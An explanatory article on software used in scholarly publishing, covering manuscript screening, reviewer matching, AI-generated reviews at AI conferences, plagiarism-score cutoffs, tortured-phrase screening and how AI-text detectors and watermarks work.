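# AI in Scholarly Publishing: Manuscript Screening, Plagiarism Detection and Peer-Review Support

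## How a manuscript moves through a journal and where software is used

Scholarly publishing is how researchers make their findings public in journals and conference proceedings. Before a journal accepts an article, the editor normally asks a few other specialists to read it and advise on whether it is sound. This is called peer review, and the reviewers are mostly unpaid. Editors have long used software for parts of their work, such as searching for copied passages. Since about 2023, they have also had to decide what to do with language models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and able to read and write prose.

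### From submission to decision

Before submitting a manuscript, researchers have to choose a journal. Several publishers offer free tools for this. Elsevier's JournalFinder, for example, compares the manuscript with published articles and lists the journals that seem closest. Some authors can also get AI feedback on a draft before submitting it. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, gave authors access to a Google tool built on the Gemini models. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) promised that reviewers would not see the tool's feedback.

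After the team uploads the manuscript, the journal's office checks it. *Artificial intelligence to support publishing and peer review* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2024), a survey of the market, is the source for most of the products that follow. Some checks are clerical. Penelope.ai compares the manuscript's structure with the journal's guidelines to check that every required part is there, and Recite matches citations in the text with entries in the reference list.

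Other checks look for possible misconduct or errors. Text-matching software finds passages that a manuscript shares with other documents and reports a similarity score, the percentage of the manuscript's text that matches documents in the software's collection. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Other programs look for duplicated or altered images, impossible statistical results, and signs that a manuscript came from a paper mill, a business that produces fabricated or low-quality papers and sells authorship of them. For drug trials, RobotReviewer tries to detect flaws and bias in the design, and SciScore rates the description of the methods from 1 to 10.

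The editor now decides whether the manuscript fits the journal and deserves a reviewer's time. If not, the editor rejects it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Software influences this decision mostly through the reports from the office checks. The editor still has to read the manuscript to judge whether the trial matters to the journal's readers.

If the manuscript passes initial screening, the editor needs reviewers who know the subject, have no conflict of interest and are willing to review it. Reviewer-finding software compares the manuscript with researchers' publications and may give each candidate an affinity score, an estimate of how well their expertise fits the manuscript. Clarivate's tool uses the Web of Science database, and Elsevier's uses Scopus.

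The reviewers then look for errors, judge the quality of the work and propose changes. A language model can help a reviewer improve a report, or it can write the whole report itself, which is called an AI review. The difference affects who is responsible for the judgement.

Finally, the editor reads the reports, which often disagree, and accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for a revision. A revised manuscript goes through much of the process again. Researchers have built programs that predict the decision from the wording of the reports. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told reviewers for its 2026 conference to expect an AI-generated summary of their discussions.

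### Rules, classifiers and language models

Vendors use "AI" for nearly all of this software, though the programs work in three quite different ways and go wrong differently too.

A program built on fixed rules follows steps that a programmer wrote. For example, Recite's task is to list the citations, list the references and report any item that appears in only one list. The same manuscript always gives the same result, and an editor can check it by hand in a minute. Such a program fails when a manuscript has something the programmer didn't foresee, such as an unusual citation style.

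A classifier learns its rule from examples that people have already labelled, such as accepted and rejected papers. A training procedure finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The classifier then gives each new manuscript a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a manuscript is flagged. The danger is that the classifier can rely on irrelevant features that happen to separate the examples. In a 2020 experiment described by Kousha and Thelwall, Skorikov and Momen predicted acceptance at a leading AI conference with 81% accuracy from surface features such as the number of tables and the number of characters in the title, although a longer title doesn't make the science better. In the same survey, Checco and colleagues trained a network on word frequencies, readability and formatting, and found that it had developed a bias against papers with grammar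 and formatting errors. This bias made its predictions more accurate, but it would also have counted against people writing in a second language.

An editor can give a language model a task in ordinary words ("list any claims in the abstract that the results do not support") and get an answer in prose, without needing a rule or a new set of labelled examples for each task. This makes the language model the only one of the three that can attempt a full review. But its answer may change from one run to the next, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Reviewers also normally agree to keep a manuscript confidential, and the company that runs a public chatbot may store any text they paste into it.

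Many products combine these methods, so an editor who is considering one should ask which part of it produces the flag.

### How conferences differ from journals

In most fields, journal articles are the most valued publications, but in computer science conference papers carry similar weight. Much of the best evidence about software in peer review comes from AI conferences, whose procedures differ enough to affect how far the results apply to journals.

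A journal takes manuscripts all year round, and an editor invites reviewers for each one and can ask for several rounds of revision. A conference has one submission deadline and a fixed schedule after it. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) required full papers by 28 July 2026, scheduled the first rejections for 24 September, gave the remaining authors one week in October to answer their reviewers, and set final decisions for 30 November, with no second round afterwards. A paper with sufficiently negative reviews in the first phase is rejected with no chance of reply, and the others receive additional reviewers, for up to five reviews in all. Reviewing is double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

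Conferences assign reviewers in bulk with software because no editor can hand-pick them for tens of thousands of papers in a few days. They also require authors to serve as reviewers. At ICLR, this requirement depends on how many papers an author submits.

AI conferences are very convenient for research on reviewing because thousands of papers go through the same steps in the same weeks. Organisers can treat one random group differently from another and compare the outcomes, which a journal with forty manuscripts a month would struggle to do. However, nearly all the papers are in computer science, and the reviewers know language models unusually well. A result from an AI conference therefore provides some evidence about reviewing in general, but only weak evidence about how a medical journal should handle a drug trial.

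### The pressure to automate

Peer review was already a heavy workload before language models. Kousha and Thelwall cite an estimate that reviewers spent more than 15 million hours a year on papers that journals then rejected, and a finding that about 20% of biomedical researchers did 69% to 94% of the reviews in 2015.

AAAI received about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 conference and more than 30,000 for 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 figure counts abstracts, which authors register about a week before the paper. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the conference's chairs, reports nearly 26,000 full papers from around 70,000 authors, of which 22,977 went into full review in the main track. To handle them, AAAI assembled a committee of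 over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's. The committee grew faster than the number of submissions, and it could only do that by taking in people with less experience. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that much reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, which makes automating it tempting.

ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. It desk-rejected 779 of them, and authors withdrew 5,042. The 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. For the 2027 meeting, the organisers limited every author to 20 papers and anyone new to the field's main conferences to one, with any excess desk-rejected at random. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) nevertheless gave a second-hand figure of 60,000 submissions for 2027 and repeated another user's claim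 that this was more than in all earlier years combined.

Submissions have also grown at arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet, after a light check by volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, written for arXiv by Boboris (2026), reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris attributed the rise in part to AI tools. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris called a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Submissions still reached another record in October, 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but a cap on each author cannot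 hold down the total if the number of authors keeps growing.

### How to judge a checking tool

A vendor's claim that a product is "95% accurate" is close to useless on its own, and readers need five terms to understand why.

Testing a tool requires knowing which manuscripts really have the problem. The reference standard is the judgement that the test treats as correct, usually that of a trained person. If that person errs, the test will count some of the tool's right answers as wrong and some of its wrong answers as right. A careful reader can settle most cases of suspected copying by comparing the two passages, but no reader can settle the quality of a paper this way, because competent reviewers disagree about it.

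Given a reference standard, sensitivity is the share of problem manuscripts that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound manuscripts that it leaves unflagged. If an editor lowers the threshold for a flag, sensitivity rises but specificity falls, because the tool flags more manuscripts of both kinds.

Neither number answers what an editor wants to know on seeing a flag, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the predictive value, the share of flagged manuscripts that really have the problem. It depends on the base rate, the share of all manuscripts checked that really have the problem:

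predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical journal checks 1,000 manuscripts, 2% of which have a problem, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 18 of the 20 problem manuscripts and also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, or 5%. Of its 67 flags, 18 are right, so the predictive value is 27%, and nearly three of every four authors under suspicion have done nothing wrong. The tool sorts 94.9% of the manuscripts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 98%.

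Most of the tool's flags are false in the 2% example because the problem is rare. If 20% of manuscripts had it, the same tool would produce 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. A vendor who tests a product on a collection in which half the papers are fraudulent will therefore report a much higher predictive value than an ordinary journal would get. Where problems are rare, improving specificity also helps more than improving sensitivity. In the 2% example, perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 27% to 29%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to about 65%.

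The tool can still be useful if a trained person checks its flags. At five minutes per flag, checking all 67 would take under six hours and find 18 real cases. If the journal instead rejected every flagged manuscript automatically, 49 of those rejections would be mistakes. At the size of AAAI's 2026 conference, with nearly 26,000 papers, the same rates would lead to about 1,270 sound papers being flagged.

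### Weak and strong evidence

Vendors' claims deserve the least trust, because the vendor chooses what to measure. In announcing Google's tool for ICLR, Google staff and the conference chairs reported that 94% of participants in an earlier pilot found the feedback helpful. This is useful evidence of satisfaction, but it doesn't show how many of the errors the tool reported were real, or how many real errors it missed.

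Tests on old papers are better. A researcher runs the tool on papers whose fate is known and counts how often its output matches the journal's or conference's decision. But that decision is an imperfect standard, because it only records what some reviewers and an editor thought at the time. The papers or their published reviews may also have been in a language model's training text. The rate of agreement also needs a baseline. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the organisers about 73% of the time. The 81% that Skorikov and Momen got from table counts and title lengths is less impressive against a baseline like that.

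Planting errors in papers avoids the problem of the reference standard, because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and where. Biswas and colleagues introduced faults into published papers and counted how many their system caught, compared with a simpler one. But real authors make errors that the experimenter didn't think to plant. A test set made up mostly of altered papers is also a poor measure of how often a system raises false flags.

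The strongest evidence comes from trials in live use, especially those that assign people or papers at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) compared two groups of reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. One group was banned from using language models and the other was allowed limited use, and the decisions on papers were almost the same. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the design intended. A test on old papers could not have revealed these violations. Live use without a comparison group provides weaker evidence. In AAAI's 2026 pilot, every paper in full review received an AI review, so there were no papers without one for comparison.

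### What the evidence supported in 2023

Kousha and Thelwall finished their review in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and it is now best read as a record of what people knew before language models came into wide use.

They found several systems for choosing a journal that scored well. One, trained on abstracts from over 880,000 papers in 1,130 biomedical journals, reached 87% accuracy. They concluded that software can sometimes help with the first checks on a manuscript, most obviously with plagiarism detection, and that statistical checking is promising. Much of the other software in use had no published academic evaluation.

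They were most confident about finding reviewers, writing that the evidence "conclusively shows" AI to be useful. That seems too strong for the evidence they had. Their main example is China's national science foundation, whose system chose at least one member of each of nearly 44,000 grant panels in 2018, with about 80% accuracy. Yet they also report that the publishers' own reviewer-finding tools had no public evaluations, and that nobody seemed to have produced robust accuracy measures for the systems that conferences use. Wide adoption shows that editors find a tool convenient, and perhaps that it saves them time, but it doesn't show whether the tool finds better reviewers.

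Kousha and Thelwall found no software that could match a human reviewer. Programs could predict accept-or-reject decisions with 74% to 86% accuracy, but only from the text of human reviews. Programs that worked from the manuscript alone produced weak reports, and any agreement with human decisions might come mostly from rejecting papers with very poor grammar or no references. Kousha and Thelwall advised against replacing human reviewers and suggested more testing, perhaps on the desk rejection of obviously poor papers.

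Their review discusses language models mainly as a possible aid to grammar and a risk to confidentiality. Three years later, AAAI promised that every main-track paper for its 2027 conference would receive an AI review in the first phase and that this review would have no role in the decision. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, set 16 November 2026 as the date authors would receive an AI review together with the human ones.

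## Checking a submission for copied text

When a journal receives a manuscript, text-matching software compares it with published work and reports the passages it shares with other documents. Vendors and many editors call this plagiarism detection, but the software only finds matching text. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. A person has to decide whether a shared passage is plagiarism by determining who wrote it first, whether the author cited the source and whether there was another sensible way to word it.

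### How text matching works

A program that checks for copied text looks up short sequences of words from the manuscript in an index, because comparing the manuscript with tens of millions of articles one at a time would be far too slow. Commercial products differ in the details, but a single example sentence can show the usual steps.

Suppose a published article contains the sentence "Patients who received the drug slept longer than patients who received a placebo." A new manuscript contains "In our trial, patients who received the drug slept longer than patients given a placebo."

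The program removes punctuation, ignores capitalization, and cuts the manuscript's sentence into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, such as "in our trial patients who" and "our trial patients who received". Fifteen words give eleven sequences. It then turns each sequence into a number with a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same number for the same words and almost never gives the same number for different words. The vendor has already done this for every document in its collection and stored the results in an index that lists, for each number, which documents contain the sequence and where. Five of the eleven numbers match the published article, from "patients who received the drug" to "drug slept longer than patients". Because these five sequences overlap, the program merges them into one nine-word passage. Nine of the fifteen words match, so if this sentence were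 the whole manuscript, its similarity score would be 60%.

An author can easily defeat this. Writing "took" for "received" and "more" for "longer" leaves no run of five shared words, and the score drops to zero. Three-word sequences such as "the drug slept" would still match, but sequences that short also appear in unrelated papers.

Papers can share even long sequences of words without copying, so a program needs to ignore common ones. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* describes a search by Sorokina and colleagues through more than 280,000 papers on arXiv. They used seven-word sequences, left out common ones such as "can be expressed in terms of the", and looked for pairs of papers in which at least four sentences shared an uncommon sequence. They found 677 pairs. People inspected 20 of these and found four innocent pairs and three almost complete duplicates. The rest shared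 only parts of a paper, such as the introduction.

The similarity score adds up the matches from all sources. A manuscript at 20% may share one long passage with one article or a few words with each of fifty articles, so the editor has to open the report to find out which.

### What the software compares a manuscript with

Many journals get text matching through a service of Crossref, the organisation where publishers register their articles. Crossref's *Similarity Check*, a leaflet for publishers, sets out the terms. Members get reduced-cost access to iThenticate, a program made by the company Turnitin, and in return they let Turnitin index the full text of their publications. To join, a publisher must have registered links to the full text of at least 90% of its journal articles.

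This exchange has produced a collection that a single publisher could not build. Crossref's *Now put your hands up for a Similarity Check update* reports that by April 2017 the collection held over 60 million full texts, 68% of everything registered with Crossref. It also reports that members checked more than four million manuscripts in 2016. The iThenticate website still gives the figure of 60 million, along with more than 90 billion web pages. An iThenticate datasheet gives 47 billion pages and also lists dissertations.

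A source outside the collection produces no match, however closely an author has copied it. Such sources include print-only books, articles from publishers that have not joined, and manuscripts that other journals are still reviewing. An older article in Scientific American pointed out that if an author sends the same paper to two journals at once, neither can find the other's copy until one of them publishes it. *Nature* asked authors to hand over any related manuscripts they had submitted elsewhere, which depends on their honesty. A publisher can also add a private collection to iThenticate. If it put its own submissions there, it could catch a paper sent to two of its journals, but not a paper sent to one of its journals and a competitor's.

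The collection is of no use when a journal doesn't check submissions against it, or doesn't act on what it finds. Jane Medwell, an education researcher, published a paper on handwriting in 2007. In June 2026 a student told her that another journal had published a nearly identical paper in 2019 under someone else's name. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Shameless cheating’* (2026), that journal removed the copy after the site's reporters asked about it. The copy had stayed up for seven years, even though word-for-word copying on this scale is the easiest kind for text matching to find, provided that the original is in the collection.

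### Choosing a cutoff

The most useful data on what score should worry editors come from Higgins, Lin and Evans (2016), in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*. They took 400 consecutive submissions to *Genetics in Medicine*, an American journal, from March 2013 to April 2014, and ran all but one through iThenticate, leaving out quotations and references. Higgins then read the passages the software had highlighted in the abstract, introduction, results and discussion, but not in the methods, where some repetition is normal. A sentence counted as plagiarised if 80% of its words matched a published paper, unless it was a standard definition or almost anyone would have worded it the same way. One plagiarised sentence was enough to count the whole manuscript as plagiarised.

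By this standard, 66 manuscripts (17%) contained plagiarism. Their average similarity score was 25.8%, against 11.5% for the other 333. But scores ranged from 9% to 53% for the plagiarised manuscripts and from 0% to 39% for the others, so no cutoff could separate the two groups.

Higgins and colleagues published the sensitivity and specificity for almost every possible cutoff, enough to work out what an editor would face at each. The reading times below use their averages of 5.9 minutes for a plagiarised manuscript and one minute for a sound one.

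| Read the report if the score is above | Manuscripts flagged | Real cases found | Real cases missed | Predictive value | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 288 | 66 | 0 | 23% | 10.2 hours |
| 10% | 235 | 63 | 3 | 27% | 9.1 hours |
| 15% | 121 | 56 | 10 | 46% | 6.6 hours |
| 20% | 77 | 46 | 20 | 60% | 5.0 hours |
| 25% | 42 | 31 | 35 | 74% | 3.2 hours |
| No cutoff, read all | 399 | 66 | 0 | 17% | 12.0 hours |

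Higgins and colleagues single out a cutoff of 15% because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity (84.8%) and specificity (80.5%). That is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the journal, but it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which few editors would agree with. At 15%, more than half of the flags are false. At 25%, about three in four flags are right, but the software misses more cases than it finds. Higgins and colleagues write that with a cutoff of 8% one in three manuscripts would be a false positive. This looks like a slip, because their table gives a specificity of 33% at that cutoff, which means that two in three sound manuscripts would be flagged.

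Given the reading times, a journal of this size probably has little need for a cutoff. Reading every report from 14 months of submissions would take about 12 hours, less than two minutes per manuscript. Reading only those above 15% would save about five and a half hours, or some 23 minutes a month, and would miss ten cases. The true saving is probably smaller, because a sound manuscript with a high score must take longer to clear than the average sound one. For a conference with 26,000 papers and the same mix, reading every report would take about 780 hours and reading only those above 15% about 430, so a cutoff would save weeks of work.

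These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. Higgins judged only passages that iThenticate had highlighted, so the figures leave out any copying it missed. One person made all the judgements. The study also chose the best cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same manuscripts, which usually makes a cutoff look a little better than it will on new ones. The standard was strict, so an editor who doesn't mind one copied sentence would find fewer real cases at every score.

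Two other journals found copying at lower rates. *Plagiarism in Manuscripts Submitted to the AJR* (Taylor, 2017) examined 110 of the 1,610 manuscripts submitted to the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, a radiology journal, in 2014. Twelve of them (11%) contained plagiarism by the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Nine of the twelve scored under 20%, and in seven, no single source accounted for 10% or more of the text. The journal missed the plagiarism in five of the manuscripts at submission and accepted two of those five.

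Taylor proposed averaging the overall score with the share from the largest single source, and reading any manuscript where the average is above 12%. This is sensible because one long match is more worrying than fifty short ones, but twelve cases are too few to set a threshold, and the rule needs testing on new manuscripts.

The *Croatian Medical Journal* began checking every submission in 2009. If a manuscript had more than 10% similar text, someone read it alongside its source. *Plagiarism detection* (Baždarić, 2012) reports that the journal found plagiarised parts in 85 manuscripts over two years, or 11%. Gasparyan, Ayvazyan and colleagues (2014), in *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals*, give the total as 754 submissions. If Croatian submissions resembled those at *Genetics in Medicine*, the 10% threshold would have missed only about one case in twenty. The difference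 between 11% and 17% may reflect what each journal counted as plagiarism more than how its authors behaved.

### Rewording, translation and borrowed ideas

All three journals measured how well a score identifies copying that the software has already highlighted. To measure how much the software misses, someone has to plant copied text and check how much of it the software finds. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) did this in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, using 15 web-based tools and documents in eight languages. They copied passages from Wikipedia, open-access papers, student theses and online articles. They left some unchanged, replaced words with synonyms in others, paraphrased others by hand, and translated some texts. They scored each tool on each document from 0 (it found one sentence or less) to 5 (it found all or nearly all of the copied text).

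| Method of copying | Average of 15 tools | Turnitin | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 (Urkund) |
| Synonyms | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 (Urkund, PlagiarismCheck.org) |
| Paraphrase | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 (PlagiarismCheck.org) |
| Translation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 (Akademia) |

Turnitin scored only 2.8 for plain copying, mostly because its collection lacked some of the sources. On passages from Wikipedia, which every vendor can index, it scored 4.9 for copied text, 4.2 for synonyms and 2.0 for paraphrase. The low overall figure therefore reflects both sources that the company had not indexed and disguised copying that the software failed to match. Unindexed sources were a more common problem in smaller languages. Turnitin scored 3.7 on the English documents but 1.6 on the Czech ones and 1.2 on the Latvian ones.

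Foltýnek and colleagues wanted to imitate a university checking its students' work, and they left out paywalled articles because Turnitin has privileged access to those. A journal using iThenticate on English manuscripts should therefore find more plain copying than these figures suggest, but there is no similar reason to expect better results on paraphrase. The tests ran in 2018 and 2019, and several vendors said before publication that they had since fixed some of the problems. Several members of the team help organise conferences that Turnitin and three other tested vendors fund, although none of the four did very well in the tests.

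Nearly every tool failed to detect text that had been copied and translated. Foltýnek and colleagues found that the only matches in the translated documents were some words that Czech and Slovak share and the entries in the reference lists, which stay the same in any language. If a submission's text shows no matches but its reference list is almost identical to another paper's, the editor has good reason to look at that paper.

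Akademia was the exception because it compares meaning as well as words. Programs of this kind typically represent each passage as a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever the wording or language. Akademia's score fell much less than the others' between plain copying (2.1) and translation (1.1), though its small collection kept both scores low. For journals, matching by meaning is likely to produce more false flags on a field's busiest topics, because legitimate papers on the same disease contain many of the same ideas.

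Copied ideas are even harder to detect, because an author can take another team's hypothesis, experimental design or line of argument and describe it in entirely new words. Gasparyan and colleagues reported concerns among experts that software could not identify stolen ideas, translated text or copied graphics, or show the author's intent. Finding a stolen idea still depends mostly on a reviewer who happens to know the original.

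### Tortured phrases

Authors who reword copied text with crude software can leave evidence of it in the wording. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described published papers in which strange phrases had replaced well-known technical terms. Artificial intelligence had become "counterfeit consciousness", a random forest (a common statistical method) "irregular timberland", and the signal-to-noise ratio "flag to clamor". No specialist would write this, since anyone able to cite the literature on random forests has seen the usual name. Cabanac and colleagues suspected automatic translation, rewriting or text generation. They also found free websites that rewrite text and introduce many such phrases.

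In May 2021 they searched the Dimensions database of scholarly literature for 30 of these phrases. The journal with the most matches was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, published by Elsevier. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days for its 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days for its early 2021 volumes. The phrases suggest that no competent reviewer had read the papers carefully, though they don't prove that anyone copied anything.

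The same researchers built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches the published literature for a list of suspicious wordings, or fingerprints. It scans 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). The screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a fingerprint can also require several words to appear close together, so that an extra word in between does not hide the phrase. Editors cannot upload a manuscript to the screener, but they can download the list and search with it. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and IOP Publishing are among the publishers that use it in some form.

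The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 6,545 tortured phrases and the number of papers retrieved with each. These numbers are easy to misread because some of the phrases also have legitimate uses. "Surface region", in papers that also contain "surface area", had 38,686 hits, but many scientists write about the region near a surface. "Corvus corone", which the list gives with a question mark as a garbled name for the crow search algorithm, had 4,621 hits. It is also the Latin name of the carrion crow, so many of those papers are presumably about birds. Someone should therefore read each paper the screener finds, and its team does sort the candidates by hand into problematic and genuine ones.

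In 2025, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues tested an alternative that a publisher can run without the Dimensions database (*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*). They compared it with the screener on articles from the publisher Hindawi and checked the first 200 results. In 100 of them, both programs had found the same listed phrases. Another 48 were false flags caused by faults in the database's indexing and the screener's searches, and 52 were articles that the new program had missed, partly because it ignored tables, figures and references. The 100 agreements show only that the listed phrases were present, not how often such phrases mean misconduct.

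No one knows how common the problem is, either. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in 2 of a sample of 101 papers, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 7%. The screener also misses any phrase that nobody has reported yet, and its list began with computing terms. Publishers are still clearing up old cases. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers in one batch, including one that used "savvy lattices" for smart grids and "shrewd homes" for smart homes.

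This trace is likely to become rarer in new papers. A current language model can paraphrase a whole article in fluent English while keeping standard terms such as "random forest". That leaves few shared word sequences for text matching to find and no odd phrases for the screener to notice. An AI-text detector might flag the result, but it estimates who wrote the words, so it may also flag an honest author who used a model to polish a draft. To show copying, an editor would still need to find the original and compare the two, and matching by meaning is the more promising way to look for it.

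### Whose manuscripts the check catches

In the study of *Genetics in Medicine*, 55 of the 66 plagiarised manuscripts came from countries where English is not an official language. These countries supplied 167 of the 399 submissions. About 33% of their manuscripts contained copied text, compared with about 5% of those from English-speaking countries. Authors who write in a second language have an obvious motive to copy well-written sentences, and Baždarić lists poor English among the main reasons for copying, along with ignorance of the rules and different cultural values.

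The software found real shared text in all 66 manuscripts, so this evidence is not enough to call it biased. Judging whether it treats the two groups fairly would also require knowing how the 65 false flags at the 15% cutoff were divided between them, which Higgins and colleagues do not report. Their data do show that the choice of cutoff affects the groups differently. The ten American cases had a median score of 17%, and the 23 Chinese cases had a median of 29%. A journal that checked only manuscripts scoring above 25% would have caught more than half of the Chinese cases but fewer than half of the American ones, and its editors might then have overestimated the share of copying that comes from China.

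The journal tried to help by publishing instructions in Chinese that explained its rules on plagiarism. Copied text appeared in 23 of 53 Chinese manuscripts before the instructions were published and 13 of 31 afterwards, which is about the same rate. With so few manuscripts, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. It may also be that few authors read the instructions, or that knowing the rules does not make it easier to write in English.

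Much of what the software finds is the authors' own earlier writing. It accounted for 35 of the 66 cases at *Genetics in Medicine* and was the largest source in nine of the twelve at the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. At the *Croatian Medical Journal*, the share was only about a quarter. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, calls this practice text recycling and accepts that some repetition in methods sections is legitimate. A team that has run the same laboratory procedure for ten years gains nothing by rewording its description each time, and readers may wrongly conclude that the procedure has changed.

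Reusing results is far more serious, because anyone who later combines the studies may count the same patients twice. Higgins and colleagues found no reused data in their sample. The similarity score does not distinguish between the two kinds of repetition, so a productive group that reuses a standard methods section can score higher than someone who has plagiarised a whole paragraph from another person's discussion section.

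### From the score to a decision

If *Genetics in Medicine* had automatically rejected every manuscript with a similarity score above 15%, it would have turned away 65 sound manuscripts along with 56 of the 66 plagiarised ones. Sparing every sound manuscript would have required a cutoff of 39%, which would have caught only eight of the plagiarised ones. Baždarić is therefore right to advise against ever rejecting a paper on the similarity report alone.

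An editor reading the report should look first at the largest single match, then at the section it appears in, whether the manuscript cites the source, and whether the two papers share an author. Crossref warns that the report shows only a snippet of a paywalled source, so the editor may need to get the full article before accusing anyone. The *Croatian Medical Journal* did not tolerate plagiarism in the discussion section, but it let authors rewrite a copied methods section and then publish. Similarly, *Genetics in Medicine* had accepted nine of the 66 manuscripts, and in four of those it had noticed that the authors reused their own text and asked them to rewrite it.

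The journal had rejected the other 57, nearly all without review and apparently for reasons other than copying, since it normally ran iThenticate only just before acceptance. Higgins and colleagues traced 37 of these to other journals, which had published 34 of them with almost exactly the same text. An editor who has already seen the copying can at least mention it in the rejection letter, which takes one sentence and gives an honest author the chance to fix it.

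Plagiarism checks have become common, at least in medicine. Gasparyan and colleagues cite a study of 399 influential biomedical journals in which only 28% screened for plagiarism. In *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?*, a 2025 review of the websites of 241 journals, 86% reported using text-matching software or some other check. Almost none of them published a similarity score that would cause concern. Gasparyan and colleagues wanted journals to define plagiarism quantitatively and tell authors what overlap is unacceptable, which would make decisions more predictable. But dishonest authors could use a published cutoff to work out how much rewording is enough, and editors may come to rely on the score alone. Journals would do better to publish which sections they check, how they treat text reused from an author's earlier work, and who reads the report before anyone makes a decision.

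## Detecting text written by language models

When text-matching software flags a passage, the editor can open the source and compare the two. A flag from an AI-text detector comes with no source, because a language model composes new sentences. The editor has only a score, which the author cannot easily disprove. In *From the Turing Test to AI detectors*, a letter to an anaesthesiology journal, Doğan and Doğan (2026) call such accusations "inherently ambiguous" for this reason.

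Using a language model is also less clearly an offence than plagiarism is. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 let authors use AI if they disclosed it and only 27 banned it. Most editors therefore need to know how an author used a language model, but detectors are much worse at showing this than at showing whether the author used one.

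### How detectors work

A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next word and usually picking a likely one. A detector can run a finished text through a language model of its own and measure how predictable the words were. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is 5 if the model assigns every word a probability of one in five, and 50 if the probability is one in fifty. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies from sentence to sentence, because it tends to vary more in human writing.

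This method needs only a scoring model and a threshold. It fails when people write predictably, as they do in methods sections or in a second language with a limited vocabulary. It also works poorly on text from new models. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three based on predictability, caught every review that older models had written from the paper alone, but only about 70% when the researchers used newer models and more varied prompts.

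Pangram, the commercial detector that appears in most recent studies, is a classifier trained on human texts paired with machine-written texts that resemble them, so that subject matter doesn't distinguish the two. Its developers then look for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on similar ones. Pangram divides a long document into windows of a few hundred words and scores each one.

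A classifier needs new training examples whenever a new language model comes out. For *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (January 2026), Richard She had several models rewrite sections of ten old papers. The classifier Pangram flagged every section by three of the models as fully AI-written, but only seven of the ten abstracts by GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released.

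A statistical watermark works only if the company running the model adds it while the model is writing. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before each new word, and the model leans towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A person would hit green about half the time, so for g green words out of n,

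z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

shows how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations. A 200-word abstract with 140 green words has a z of 5.7, which a human writer would reach roughly once in 100 million abstracts.

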